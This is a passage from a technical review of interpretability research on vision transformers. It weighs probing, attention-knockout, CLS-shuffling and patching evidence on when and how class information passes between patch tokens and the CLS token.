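In *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025) traced class information block by block through a CLIP ViT-L/14, a 24-block network trained to match images with their captions. They divided the patch tokens into types before probing them. Two or three tokens per image have unusually large states and attract much of the attention, and others take over this role if the first ones are masked. They call the remaining patch tokens normal.

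At each layer, the tokens of each type were averaged and a linear probe was fitted to predict ImageNet's classes. The average normal token classified better than the CLS token in the middle layers, but the CLS token classified better in the last layers.

Raghu and colleagues found a similar pattern in their JFT-300M network, where the average of the tokens did about as well as the CLS token until the last several blocks. The networks differ in size, patch size and training task, so the CLS token's late advantage is not specific to one of them. The patch tokens' lead in CLIP's middle layers is harder to interpret, because Lu and colleagues' probe compares one CLS token with the average of roughly 250 patch tokens, and averaging suppresses local detail. Single patch tokens could be much worse than the CLS token at the same depth, and the probe would not show it.

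### How the training method shifts the depth

The depth also depends on the training objective. *Teaching Matters* (Walmer, Suri and colleagues, 2022) compared six ViT-B/16 models. One was trained on labelled images, and another, CLIP, on images with captions. DINO and MoCo v3 were trained without labels to match different views of the same image. MAE and BEiT were trained to fill in hidden patches, MAE by predicting their pixels and BEiT by predicting codes for them.

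Walmer and colleagues used clustering instead of a trained probe. They ran 5,000 images from 50 ImageNet classes through each model, took the CLS token or the average patch token after each block, and sorted the resulting vectors into 50 groups without using the labels. They measured purity, the share of images that belong to the most common class in their group. High purity means images of the same class already lie close together. This is a stricter test than a probe, which can pick out a class direction even if other differences between images are much larger.

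In the model trained with labels, the purity of the average patch token rose earlier than that of the CLS token. Walmer and colleagues infer that this model's patch tokens play a larger role than its CLS token in gathering class information in the early layers. In the other five models, the average patch token and the CLS token had similar purity in blocks 1–7, but the patch token's purity was lower in the final blocks.

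The supervised model bears on the disagreement between Raghu and Vilas. Like Vilas and colleagues' main models, it was trained on ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet's thousand classes, and Walmer and colleagues don't list it among the models whose patch tokens fell behind at the end. The average token did fall behind in Raghu and colleagues' network, which was trained on JFT-300M. This is more indirect evidence that training on the tested classes makes a difference, although the measurements differed.

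Class information appeared earlier in the CLS tokens of DINO and MoCo than in those of models trained with labels or captions, but the latter contained more of it by the end. In BEiT's CLS token, it declined in the last blocks. BEiT has no separate decoder to reconstruct the missing content, so its last blocks have to do so. The states of these blocks resemble those of the early blocks more than those of the middle ones, and Walmer and colleagues think the last blocks are recreating local information.

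They also averaged only the patch tokens that lay on an object and grouped the results by the object's class. Purity tended to improve with depth but peaked around blocks 9–11, or earlier in BEiT, so the final block was often not the best one for reading an object's class from its patch tokens.

Block numbers don't transfer directly between models of different sizes. Walmer and colleagues extended the CLS analysis to 24-block versions of the supervised and CLIP models, and the curves agreed with those of the 12-block versions when depth was measured as a fraction of the network. Information that appeared by block 6 of 12 would therefore appear by about block 12 of 24. The same may be true of patch tokens, but this comparison covered only CLS tokens.

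More recent models also differ in how much class information can be read from their patch tokens. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) compared the CLS token with the average of the patch tokens on CUB, a dataset of bird species. With DINOv2, the CLS token reached 89.49% accuracy and the patch average reached 68.55%. The two were about equal in a supervised ViT, and the patch average was better in BEiT. The DINOv2 and supervised results resemble the late-block pattern Walmer and colleagues found in DINO and their supervised model.

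*RADIO1D* (2026) compared the tokens of DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 by position. Tokens near the centre did better overall. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so this would fit the early advantage of object patches in Vilas and colleagues' results. DINOv3's tokens were better on average, but three of SigLIP 2's tokens, at the same positions in every image, stood out as summaries of the whole image. An average over positions can hide such exceptions. These results compare models and positions rather than blocks, so they don't show at what depth class information first appears.

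The table lists the results on depth. The studies do not share a common threshold for "onset", so the last column gives each study's observation.

| Model | Method | Depth at which patch tokens carry the class |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 trained on JFT-300M (Raghu and colleagues) | Ten-image probe of each patch token | No strong onset; accuracy remains poor in late blocks |
| The same model (Raghu and colleagues) | Ten-image probe of the average token | Level with the CLS token until the last several blocks, then flat |
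| ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16 trained on ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet (Vilas and colleagues) | Class projection of each patch token | Rank improves from early blocks; the correct class ranks first in 61–73% of tokens in the last block |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (Lu and colleagues) | Probe of the average normal patch token | Ahead of the CLS token in middle blocks, behind it in the last ones |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 (Walmer and colleagues) | Clustering of the average patch token | Rises earlier than in the CLS token |
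| CLIP, DINO, MoCo v3, MAE and BEiT, all ViT-B/16 (Walmer and colleagues) | Clustering of the average patch token | Comparable with the CLS token in blocks 1–7, lower in the final blocks |

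## Do patch tokens get this information from one another or from the CLS token?

A patch token that covers only grass may learn that the image shows a zebra either directly from other patch tokens or through the CLS token. Vilas and colleagues tested both routes with attention knockout and found that the patch tokens of their ViT-B/32 relied on one another but not on the CLS token. In *FlowCut*, Tong, Jin and colleagues (2025) instead argue from attention maps that the CLS token relays information between distant patches.

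### Knockout of each route

In the intact ViT-B/32, the correct class ranks first in 60.73% of patch tokens after the last block. When Vilas and colleagues set the attention weights between different patch tokens to zero, this share fell to 0.12%, close to the chance level of 0.1%. When they removed the attention weights between the patch tokens and the CLS token instead, the share did not change.

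They conclude that patch tokens can't build up class information in isolation and don't need to extract it from the CLS token. They note that this agrees with *Scaling Vision Transformers*, where models trained without a CLS token performed about as well as models with one. That result is weaker evidence, because a network trained without a CLS token could not have learned to rely on one.

How much the first knockout proves depends on which links it removed. According to the paper, it removed each patch token's attention to every other patch token. A patch token could still attend to itself and to the CLS token, so information about the zebra's stripes could have reached the CLS token in one block and a grass token in the next. On this reading, the route through the CLS token was still available but was not enough on its own.

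The code allows another reading of the first knockout. Its documentation, reproduced by the open-source software index Ecosyste.ms, calls the two knockouts `self_only` and `no_cls`. Taken literally, `self_only` means that each patch token attends only to itself, which would also block information from the CLS token. The first knockout would then show only that patch tokens need information from some other token, and would not test the CLS relay on its own.

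| Routes open to the patch tokens | Patch tokens in which the correct class ranks first |
|---|---|
| Other patch tokens and the CLS token | 60.73% |
| Other patch tokens only | Unchanged |
| The CLS token only (according to the paper), or neither (if `self_only` is literal) | 0.12% |

The paper doesn't specify whether the second knockout stopped the patch tokens from attending to the CLS token, the CLS token from attending to the patch tokens, or both. Any of these would prevent the CLS token from relaying image information to the patch tokens, as long as the knockout covers every block. If the CLS token can't attend to the patch tokens, its state is the same for every image, so it contains no information about the image. Blocking attention in the other direction prevents the patch tokens from receiving whatever the CLS token collects.

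The paper doesn't state which blocks the knockouts covered, but they probably covered all 12. The documented knockout command has options for the model and the type of cut but not for the block, whereas the command for training probes takes a layer number. The fall to near chance also suggests that every block was cut, since patch tokens could have exchanged information in any uncut block.

### Damage from the knockout itself

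The 0.12% figure is lower than expected if the first knockout only stopped patches from exchanging information. A patch's own content already favours some classes, so a network that processed each patch separately should beat chance by some margin. The knockout may therefore also have disrupted the processing of local content.

The first knockout removes at least 48 of a patch token's 50 links, while cutting the token off from the CLS token removes only one. Vilas and colleagues don't mention rescaling the remaining weights, so the first knockout probably shrank the attention layer's updates in every block. Part of the contrast between the two knockouts may therefore come from how much each disturbs the network, rather than from which route it closes.

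If the paper's description of the first knockout is right, leaving the weights unscaled avoided inflating the CLS token's contribution. Blocking the links before the softmax would have inflated it. But the CLS token was collecting information from patch tokens that the knockout had already damaged, so it had less to relay than usual.

A fairer test would replace the content that patch tokens receive from one another with its average over many images, much as Neo and colleagues did with the image tokens of LLaVA. The patch tokens would still receive an update from the usual number of tokens, but that update would contain nothing specific to the image.

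The second knockout is more convincing because accidental damage would most likely have lowered the share of patch tokens that predict the class, but the share stayed the same. This model's patch tokens can therefore reach their usual level of class information without the CLS token. They may still get some information from the CLS token in the intact model, if other patch tokens make up for the loss when that route is blocked.

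### A ViT-B/16 with no CLS token in its first 11 blocks

*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* reports a similar intervention on a pretrained ViT-B/16. The experimenters removed the CLS token from blocks 1–11, so patch tokens attended only to one another, and then inserted a CLS token at block 12. The inserted token's state came from running the network on the CLS token without any patches, so it was the same for every image.

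The altered network still classified 78.61% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, compared with 84.20% for the intact network. The correct class was among its top five predictions for 94.18% of images, down from 97.16%. The patch tokens had reached block 12 without any relay, and together they contained enough information for the CLS token to identify the class in most images after one attention layer. Each patch token may have held only part of this information, because the CLS token could combine their contributions in that layer.

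The missing relay can explain at most part of the 5.59-point loss, unless the other changes to the network did no harm. The CLS token also missed 11 blocks in which it would normally attend to the patch tokens, and it entered block 12 in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. The experiment measured the model's final prediction, so it complements the knockout by Vilas and colleagues, which measured what the patch tokens contained.

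The order in which tokens acquire class information also counts against the CLS token as the main source. At some depths in Walmer and colleagues' supervised ViT-B/16 and Lu and colleagues' CLIP model, the averaged patch tokens had more class information than the CLS token, and the CLS token can't supply information it doesn't yet have. But a single patch token may still have had less than the CLS token.

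### The case for the CLS token as a relay

Tong and colleagues wanted to pass fewer patch tokens from a vision transformer to a language model. To decide which ones to discard, they traced what they call information flow through the attention maps. For each token in each layer, they recorded the token it attended to most as its main source and the token that attended to it most as its main destination.

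In the early layers, each patch token attended mostly to its neighbours and the CLS token, while the CLS token spread its attention over most of the image. In deeper layers, the patch tokens concentrated on a small group of distant patches, which Tong and colleagues call hub tokens, and the CLS token's attention gradually narrowed to the same group. The average distance between a patch token and its main source tended to increase with depth.

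The CLS token's role in relaying information between patches is inferred by elimination. In early layers, patch tokens have little direct access to distant patches, but the CLS token has access to nearly all of them. Patch tokens later attend to distant hub tokens, so the information that directs their attention there must have come from the CLS token.

The inference doesn't account for information passing along chains of neighbouring patches. LLaVA-1.5, one of the models in *FlowCut*, uses 576 patch tokens in a 24 × 24 grid. If information moves only two patches per block, it can still cross half the grid in six blocks. In *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains*, Erel, Dünkel and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual reading of attention maps for a related reason: a single row shows only the tokens that a given token attends to directly, but those tokens attend to others in turn. They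 also found that tokens from similar regions of an image tend to attend to one another, so information can spread within a region without the CLS token.

A token may also get most of its information from tokens other than the one it attends to most. Suppose a patch token gives 10% of its attention to the CLS token and 0.1% to each of 500 distant patches. If no other token gets more than 10%, the CLS token counts as its main source under the criterion in *FlowCut*, even though the distant patches together receive 50% of its attention.

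A large attention weight also doesn't guarantee that a token passes on much information. Tong and colleagues report that some of the tokens the CLS token attended to strongly had very small value vectors, so they warn against ranking tokens by attention alone. The same caution applies to the attention that patch tokens give the CLS token in early layers. In block 1, for example, the CLS token has no information about the image to pass on.

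A patch token can attend to a hub token without prior information about it. If a hub token's key matches the queries of most patch tokens, those patch tokens will attend to it, whether or not the CLS token has passed them any information.

With *FlowCut*'s pruning method, LLaVA-1.5 kept 96.0% of its average performance across 12 benchmarks after pruning from 576 tokens to 64. This supports using the CLS token's attention, together with other criteria, to choose which tokens to keep. But it provides little evidence about the relay, because the method would work as long as the CLS token attends to the patches that matter, however information reached them.

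The knockouts contradict the claim that a relay is necessary, at least for class information in a ViT-B/32. They don't rule out a relay in the larger models that Tong and colleagues studied. A ViT-B/32 divides a 224-pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid, so any two patches are at most six steps apart, counting diagonal steps. In a 24 × 24 grid the maximum is 23, so a shortcut through the CLS token would save more steps. The relay might also matter for information other than the class, such as the layout of a scene. Repeating the second knockout on the vision transformer in LLaVA-1.5 would test the claim in the model it was made about.

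### Copied class information and learned context

If patch tokens get class information from one another, a background token could get it in two ways. In a photo of a zebra, it could copy "zebra" from the tokens on the animal or derive it from other background tokens that represent dry grass and acacia trees. To tell these apart, Vilas and colleagues removed either the object's tokens or the background tokens from the input of their ViT-B/32. They did this after adding the position embeddings, so the remaining tokens kept their position information.

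| Patch tokens measured | With the whole image | With the other region removed |
|---|---|---|
| Object | 71.91% | 44.70% |
| Background | 56.24% | 38.68% |

The figures are again the share of last-block tokens in which the correct class ranks first. Background tokens lost only 31% of their share when the object was removed. If they could only copy the class from the object, their share should have fallen to about 0.1%. Vilas and colleagues conclude that the model has learned what usually surrounds each class. Object tokens lost 38% of their share when the background was removed, so the background helps them too.

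The test shows what background tokens can do when the object is missing, but they may normally copy information from the object and use context only when it is absent. Some information about the object may also have survived its removal. A 32-pixel patch on the object's outline contains part of the object and part of the background, whether it is labeled as object or background. The gap left by the missing tokens could reveal the object's shape, because the remaining tokens still carry their positions.

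*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* masked the whole rectangle around the object, including some background, which leaves fewer such traces. With this mask, a ViT-B/32 had a normalised top-five accuracy of 28.10%, compared with 98.44% on full images. Vilas and colleagues found the correct class ranked first in 38.68% of background tokens, a higher figure despite the stricter criterion. The gap is consistent with traces of the object having helped the background tokens, but it could also arise because the studies used different images, or because one scored whole images and the other scored tokens. Still, 28.10% is far above the 0.5% expected from five random guesses, so the background alone carries class information.

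With the background masked instead, the same model kept a top-five accuracy of 93.91%. Losing the background therefore barely affected this measure, although it lowered the object tokens' score by 27 percentage points in the experiment by Vilas and colleagues. Part of this gap may come from the difference between top-five and top-one scoring. The CLS token may also need only some of the object tokens to indicate the right class.

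*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* concludes that information about the object had spread into the background tokens, which favours copying. Masking the patches most similar to the CLS token could improve a ViT-B/16's accuracy by 1.2%, whereas masking 70% of patches, starting with the least similar, reduced it by up to 60%. These results show that the model could classify images without the background's pixels, but not whether the background tokens had copied the class or derived it from their surroundings.

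A more direct test would paste a zebra onto a kitchen background and check which class the background tokens predict. If they predict "zebra", that information must have come from the animal, because nothing else in the image suggests it. Both processes are probably involved, because in the results so far, background tokens predicted the class less accurately without the object but still far better than chance.

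### Local links and the timing of the exchange

*Probing Information Flow in Vision Transformers Through Controlled Attention Perturbation* (2026) removed attention links on a larger scale and tested three tasks at the same sparsity. In a network with 197 tokens, 75% sparsity would leave each token attending to about 49 others. At that sparsity, image classification degraded by 7% and retrieval with CLIP by 2%. Image generation with a diffusion model degraded by 274%, perhaps because errors build up over its 250 steps.

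Keeping only links between nearby patches worked 7.6 times better than keeping only random ones. This fits the idea that information crosses the image in short steps from patch to patch. But if the CLS token kept its links to all patches, the result would also fit the account in *FlowCut*, in which patch tokens get information from their neighbours and everything else from the CLS token.

These experiments don't show at what depth patch tokens exchange class information. Vilas and colleagues apparently made the cut in all blocks at once and measured the result only after the last one, so much of the exchange could have taken place in block 12. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* argues that patch tokens remain local until the last attention layer, which then mixes their content. If so, most of the 60.73% would come from an exchange that a model with a CLS readout never uses. However, the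 correct class's rank improves steadily from early blocks onward, which suggests that at least some of the exchange happens sooner.

Knocking out the links between patches in a sliding window of blocks could settle this, but no one seems to have published such an experiment on a vision transformer trained to classify images. The closest experiment removed the CLS token from blocks 1–11 and left the links between patches intact. Shuffling the CLS token between images, as in *Lab Note*, could help with part of the question because it corrupts the relay through that token from a chosen block onward. Researchers could also address part of it by restricting communication between patches during training, which would avoid the disruption of cutting links in a trained network. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) points out that the architecture suits such control because only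 the attention layers pass information between patches. But a network trained under a restriction may learn to route information differently from an ordinary one.

Researchers could cut the patch-to-patch links and the CLS links in separate runs, using a three-block window at each of its ten possible positions in a 12-block model. They could then apply the model's classifier to the patch tokens after block 11 as well as block 12. If cutting patch-to-patch links in blocks 4 to 6 reduced class information after block 11, the patch tokens would have exchanged that information early enough for the CLS token to use it.

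## At what depth does the CLS token read the class out of the patch tokens?

The knockout experiments by Vilas and colleagues suggest that patch tokens can build up class information without the CLS token. In a model that predicts from the CLS token, that information affects the prediction only if attention moves it into the CLS token, which can happen in any block.

The CLS token may accumulate the class gradually, for example separating animals from objects by block 4, hoofed animals from other animals by block 7, and zebras from horses by block 10. Alternatively, the classes may be separated mostly in the patch tokens, with the CLS token reading the result in the last few blocks. A researcher could test this by replacing the CLS token's state halfway through the network. Accuracy should drop if the class accumulates in the CLS token, because the replacement discards what several blocks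 have computed, but it should barely change if the CLS token reads the class late.

### Probe accuracy and the size of updates

The main evidence that the CLS token accumulates class information gradually comes from probes. In *Lab Note*, linear probes on the CLS token became gradually more accurate with depth in all five models tested. Vilas and colleagues found that the CLS token's identifiability scores also rose over the blocks. The class can therefore be decoded from the CLS token well before the final block, but later blocks may not use this information.

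Raghu and colleagues measured how much each layer changes a token. They divided the length of the state entering a layer by the length of the vector that the layer adds to it:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\|z\|}{\|f(z)\|}$$

A high ratio means that the layer barely changes the state. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the CLS token's ratio was high in the first half of the network and low in the second, so the CLS token changed mostly in the later blocks. The patch tokens changed a lot in the early blocks and only a little in the later ones. Raghu and colleagues found the same pattern in a ViT-B/32, where the CLS token stayed mostly unchanged through the first few layers.

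This order fits a late read, because the patch tokens take shape before the CLS token does. But even a small early update can add class information to the CLS token. Suppose the token's state has a length of 50 and is nearly identical for every image, and block 3 adds a vector of length 1 that points in one direction for zebras and another for teapots. The state is 50 times as long as the update, so the token looks unchanged, but a linear probe can ignore the constant part and find the class in the added vector. Probe accuracy can therefore rise through blocks in which the CLS token hardly changes.

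The large late changes in the CLS token's state also don't necessarily mean that it reads from the patch tokens late. Raghu and colleagues report that in the ViT-B/32 these changes come mostly from MLP layers, which can't bring in information from the patch tokens. A large MLP update in block 11, for example, may only rework information that the CLS token collected in block 6.

### Shuffling the CLS token between images

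*Lab Note* tests the two accounts more directly by shuffling CLS tokens between images at one layer at a time. The experiment covered five pretrained base-size models with different readouts:

| Model | Readout in the experiment | Control that leaves only the CLS token |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet-21k | CLS token | Not needed |
| BEiT-B/16 | CLS token | Not needed |
| DeiT-B/16, distilled version | Average of the CLS and distillation tokens' outputs | Switch off the distillation token's output |
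| DINOv2, base size | CLS token joined to the patch average | Switch off the patch average |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Patch average | Not possible |

In the first four models, accuracy stayed high unless the shuffle was in the last layers. Probes had found class information in the CLS token at earlier layers, so the models could lose that information and still classify the images.

With the CLS token as the only readout, a shuffle at the last layer reduced accuracy to chance, as expected. The other readouts contributed when they were switched on, most of all when the shuffle came late. In DeiT, switching off the distillation token's output made a difference only when the shuffle was in the later layers. In DINOv2, switching off the patch average lowered accuracy by a more nearly constant amount wherever the shuffle took place. *Lab Note* suggests that this is because DINOv2's classifier receives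 its two inputs side by side while DeiT averages its two outputs, but doesn't test the idea.

DeiT's control switches off the distillation token's output but leaves the token in the network, where it still holds information about its own image. The CLS token can attend to it in later blocks and could recover the class from there rather than from the patch tokens. ViT-B/16 and BEiT have no distillation token, so their results are cleaner evidence that the CLS token reads the class from the patch tokens in late blocks.

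For CLIP, this experiment can't show at what depth the CLS token reads the class. CLIP's training objective acts on the CLS token, but the version tested here classified images from the patch average, using a newly trained linear classifier. Shuffling the CLS token never had much effect because the classifier didn't use its final value. Overall accuracy was poor, and a probe on the final CLS token did better than the patch average.

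The shuffle gives some evidence that CLIP's patch tokens don't depend much on the CLS token. After the shuffle, the patch tokens could attend to a CLS token that carried information about the wrong image, yet their average still classified images about as well as before. This is consistent with the knockout results from Vilas and colleagues, although the low starting accuracy makes a drop harder to detect.

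### What shuffling leaves in place

*Lab Note* concludes that the network never uses the information in early CLS tokens. That goes further than the experiment allows. The CLS token's state after block $b$, for an image $x$, has two parts:

$$z_b^0(x) = c_b + e_b(x)$$

Here $c_b$ is the average CLS state over all images, and $e_b(x)$ is the difference between image $x$'s CLS state and that average. Shuffling replaces $e_b(x)$ with $e_b(y)$ from another image and leaves $c_b$ unchanged. The result is still a normal CLS state for that depth, because it has a typical length and produces queries and keys of roughly the kind that later layers learned to work with.

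The network could therefore need an early CLS token for its $c_b$ even if shuffling the token does no harm. For instance, $c_b$ may determine which patch tokens the CLS token attends to in the next block, or give the patch tokens a constant vector that the network has been trained to depend on. Testing this would require removing the token or replacing it with something that isn't a CLS state.

The network may also use $e_b(x)$ in normal operation, with the patch tokens as a backup. After a shuffle, the later blocks must remove or outweigh the other image's class evidence, and the patch tokens can evidently supply enough evidence for the correct class to do that. The early image-specific content of the CLS token is therefore replaceable, even if the network normally uses it.

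*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* reports a more drastic test, in which a ViT-B/16 had no CLS token before block 12 and so lost both $c_b$ and $e_b(x)$ in the first 11 blocks. The model kept 93% of its normal accuracy, and the paper concludes that the CLS token captures global information mostly in the last layer. In the intact network, however, the CLS token may also read from the patch tokens in blocks 10 and 11, and contributions from earlier blocks may explain some of the lost accuracy. Huang and Chang's patching experiments also suggest late reading, though on a different task, since the CLS token affected their model's count only in late blocks.

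### How quickly the class returns

A follow-up to *Lab Note* by the same researcher measured how fast the CLS token recovers from a shuffle. It used the same ViT-B/16 on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes and downsized images. The researcher shuffled the CLS tokens at one layer, then checked each layer with a probe trained on CLS tokens from normal runs.

Probe accuracy fell almost to chance at the shuffled layer. In the earliest and latest layers, the CLS token recovered quickly, and even a shuffle one layer earlier had relatively little effect. But in the middle layers, shuffles further back still lowered accuracy, so the CLS token there seems to depend partly on what it held before. The follow-up interprets this as the CLS token gradually accumulating at least the information that these probes detect.

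Both accounts may therefore be right about different depths. The CLS token accumulates some class information in the middle blocks, but it can read enough from the patch tokens near the end to do without that earlier information. Fast recovery in the last layers also fits the result for the ViT-B/16 that has a CLS token only in block 12.

The middle layers may also appear sensitive because a shuffled CLS token carries another image's class in the format the probes learned to detect. The CLS token may have collected the right class again while the probe still responded to traces of the wrong one. Replacing the CLS token with the average state $c_b$ would avoid this, because the average favours no particular image. If the middle layers then recovered in one block, they would not be accumulating much.

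### Reading DINOv2's patch tokens with other CLS tokens

The class could appear late in the CLS token because the patch tokens don't contain it in readable form until the last blocks, or because they contain it sooner but the CLS token can't yet read it. The follow-up also included an experiment that helps distinguish these explanations, using blocks 9–12 of the base-size DINOv2 and a subset of ImageNet.

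The procedure recorded the tokens entering each of the four blocks during an unmodified forward pass. It then reran a single block with a different CLS token, drawn at random from a distribution learned for this purpose. A small trained network predicted the class from this token's output. The random token contained no information about the image, so any class information in its output must have come from the other tokens in that block.

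For comparison, the experiment decoded the class in the same way from the model's own CLS token. The random tokens allowed fairly accurate classification even at block 9. They gave substantially higher accuracy than the CLS token in the earlier of the four blocks, but in blocks 11 and 12 the CLS token was as good or better.

At least three blocks before the end, DINOv2's patch tokens therefore hold the class in a form that a single block can extract, but the model's own CLS token doesn't yet extract it as well. The delay seems to come from the CLS token. Its state at block 9 produces queries suited to whatever that block does in the normal network, whereas the random tokens were trained to extract the class. These tokens work as a learned attention pool attached to a middle block, and like any probe they show what information is available rather than what the model uses.

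Another version kept the model's own CLS token and added the random token alongside it. If the CLS token held class information that the patch tokens lacked, this version should have done better, because the random token could attend to both. It performed almost the same, if anything slightly worse. The follow-up takes this as evidence that the patch tokens duplicate the CLS token's information. The random token may instead have attended little to the CLS token, which was only one of a few hundred tokens.

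These results are preliminary because the training settings were not tuned and accuracy was still improving when training stopped. Most runs also started from weights learned for block 11, which helped in the earlier blocks but hurt the model's own CLS token in block 12. Starting from fresh weights might therefore widen the CLS token's lead in the last block. Both write-ups are informal notes that have not been peer reviewed, and their findings on timing would be firmer if other groups repeated them on more models.

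### Models that add the CLS token late

If the CLS token needs only the last few blocks to read the class, a model trained without it in the earlier blocks should lose little. Touvron and colleagues tried this while developing CaiT. They trained versions of DeiT-Small, a 12-block model, that differed only in where the CLS token joined the patch tokens:

| Blocks completed before the CLS token joins | ImageNet accuracy |
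|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary DeiT-Small) | 79.9% |
| 2 | 80.0% |
| 4 | 80.0% |
| 8 | 80.0% |
| 10 | 80.5% |
| 11 | 80.3% |
| No CLS token; average of the patch tokens | 80.3% |

Removing the CLS token from the first 10 blocks didn't reduce accuracy, which was highest when two blocks remained for it to read from the patch tokens. Touvron and colleagues suggest that the CLS token disturbs attention among the patch tokens in earlier blocks. They also argue that with fewer than two blocks for reading, it gets little more than a weighted average of the patch tokens. The accuracy differences are small, and with 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, each figure has a sampling error of about 0.2 percentage points, before counting any variation between training runs. The table is good evidence that this model doesn't need the CLS token in its early blocks, but weaker evidence that having it there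 does harm.

The full CaiT design also stops updating the patch tokens once the CLS token is added. A version with 10 ordinary blocks and two reading blocks scored 80.3%, the same as a model that averages the patch tokens, and needed less computation than DeiT-Small. Adding the two reading blocks to 12 ordinary ones raised accuracy to 80.8%, but that model is deeper. In a 36-block model with several other improvements, the reading blocks added only 0.2 points (83.0% to 83.2%).

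In attention maps from a small CaiT model, the CLS token attended mainly to the object in the first block where it reads the patch tokens. In the second, its attention seemed to shift to the context or the whole image. Touvron and colleagues base this on a handful of images, so it may not hold in general.

Late insertion doesn't work equally well under every training method. Marouani and colleagues trained large models with the self-supervised DINOv2 method and compared the ordinary design with CaiT's:

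| Model | ImageNet accuracy, ordinary design | ImageNet accuracy, CaiT design |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, large | 85.3% | 84.0% |
| The same with attention bias | 85.4% | 85.2% |

Attention bias gives each attention head an extra learned key and value that don't belong to any token and are the same for every image. Adding the CLS token only at the end lowered performance by 1.3 points without attention bias and by 0.2 points with it.

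In this case, the early CLS token may be useful for something other than its information about the image. Adding a constant key and value recovered most of the loss, even though they can't hold information about a particular image. The patch tokens may have directed surplus attention to the early CLS token, and the attention bias could then have served the same purpose. Marouani and colleagues don't test this explanation, and attention bias may have helped the CaiT design in some other way.

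### Separate weights for the two kinds of token

Marouani and colleagues also looked for the depth at which CLS and patch tokens most need different treatment. The normalisation before attention separated the two kinds of token most strongly in the first blocks and near the end. They suggest that the early separation arises because the CLS token starts as a learned vector rather than a piece of the image, and that the late separation arises because these blocks are close to the training objective.

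They then gave the two kinds of token separate weights in different parts of a 24-block DINOv2 model. The best version had separate normalisation weights in every block and separate query, key and value matrices in the first third of the network, which added 8% more parameters. The average score for labelling image regions rose from 64.5 to 66.6, and the average error in estimating depth in a scene fell from 1.232 to 1.165. ImageNet accuracy fell from 85.4% to 85.2%. Separate query, key and value matrices did not clearly help when the two kinds of token shared their normalisation weights.

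A Base model trained with labels also got better at labelling regions on the PASCAL VOC dataset, where its score rose from 48.9 to 50.7, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 81.8% to 81.7%. The Large version didn't benefit. Marouani and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a loss on the patch tokens, which lets their local detail deteriorate during long training.

When Marouani and colleagues gave the CLS and patch tokens separate weights in all the layers of the second half, in addition to separate normalisation weights throughout, ImageNet accuracy was 85.2%, slightly below the baseline, and the score for labelling regions stayed at 64.5. Classification should have improved if the CLS token does its important reading near the end and shared weights hold it back, so shared weights evidently don't limit the late read much in this model. The improvements came from separating weights in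 the early blocks and were in the patch tokens, so having the CLS token in those blocks does seem to harm the patch tokens, whether or not the network later uses what the CLS token collects there.

### Which blocks write to CLIP's output

The CLS token's final state is a sum that researchers can take apart. Gandelsman and colleagues did this for CLIP in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2023). In the notation used so far, with $m_\ell$ for what the MLP of block $\ell$ adds to the CLS token,

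$$z_L^0 = z_0^0 + \sum_{\ell} m_\ell + \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{\ell,h,i}$$

where $c_{\ell,h,i}$ is the vector that head $h$ in block $\ell$ brings from token $i$. Summing these vectors over heads and tokens gives the direct contribution of one attention layer. Summing over layers and heads instead gives the direct contribution of one patch token.

*Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024), which builds on the method, reports that the last few attention layers have a significant direct effect on the final state. This is better evidence for a late read than the size of updates, because attention layers, unlike MLP layers, can bring in information from patch tokens. Gandelsman and colleagues also matched individual heads in the last four blocks of CLIP's 24-block model with short text descriptions. Some heads matched descriptions of where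 the photograph was taken, and others matched descriptions of the number of people in it. The late read may therefore consist of many specialised reads rather than a single transfer of the class.

The decomposition attributes each vector to the layer that wrote it last. If block 8 adds "striped animal" to the CLS token and the MLP of block 22 turns this into "zebra", the "zebra" vector counts as a contribution from block 22. Block 8 may also have changed the CLS token's queries and so determined what it read later. The early blocks can therefore make a large indirect contribution even if their direct contribution is small. Measuring the indirect contribution would require an intervention, such as shuffling at block 8 in a CLIP model that classifies from its CLS token.

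In the final layers of CLIP ViT-L/14, Lu and colleagues replaced the few patch tokens that attract unusually high attention with nearby normal ones. When the model matched images with captions from the COCO dataset, the share of queries whose top match was correct rose from 35.33% to 37.47%. CLIP uses its CLS token for this matching, so changing patch tokens this late could affect the result only if the CLS token was still reading from them.

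## If a probe finds the class in a token, does the model use it there?

The shuffling experiments in *Lab Note* showed that a probe can find class information in early CLS tokens even though losing it does the network little harm. Huang and Chang looked for such mismatches in patch tokens as well, by probing and patching the same network at every depth. Their network counts objects instead of naming them, so the image-level information is a number from 1 to 10.

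### A network that counts black shapes

Huang and Chang took a ViT-B/32 pretrained on ImageNet-21k and then ImageNet, gave it a classifier with ten outputs, and fine-tuned it on artificial images. They made 100 images for each count and kept a quarter for testing. After 225 epochs, the network made no errors on the training or test images.

The images contain black squares that fill one patch and black rectangles that fill three. A single patch of a rectangle looks exactly like a square, so the network has to combine information from neighbouring patches, rather than just count black ones, to identify three of them as one object.

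Huang and Chang ran six patching experiments on their main pair of images, one with a square and a rectangle and one with only the square:

| State copied | Copied from | Copied into | Change in the answer | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Two-object image | One-object image | 1 to 2 | Early blocks |
| Empty patches in the rectangle's place | One-object image | Two-object image | 2 to 1 | Early blocks |
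| Square | Two-object image | One-object image | 1 to 2 | Middle blocks |
| Square | One-object image | Two-object image | 2 to 1 | Middle blocks |
| CLS token | Two-object image | One-object image | 1 to 2 | Final blocks |
| CLS token | One-object image | Two-object image | 2 to 1 | Final blocks |

They patched 20 image pairs with various counts and report the same general pattern.

They took the CLS token, one random object patch and one random background patch from each image, and trained a linear probe on each kind of token at each depth to predict the count. Chance is 10%, since the ten counts are equally common. A single probe here has to work for object patches anywhere in the image, whereas Raghu and colleagues trained a separate probe for each position.

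### Early blocks: an object counts only for itself
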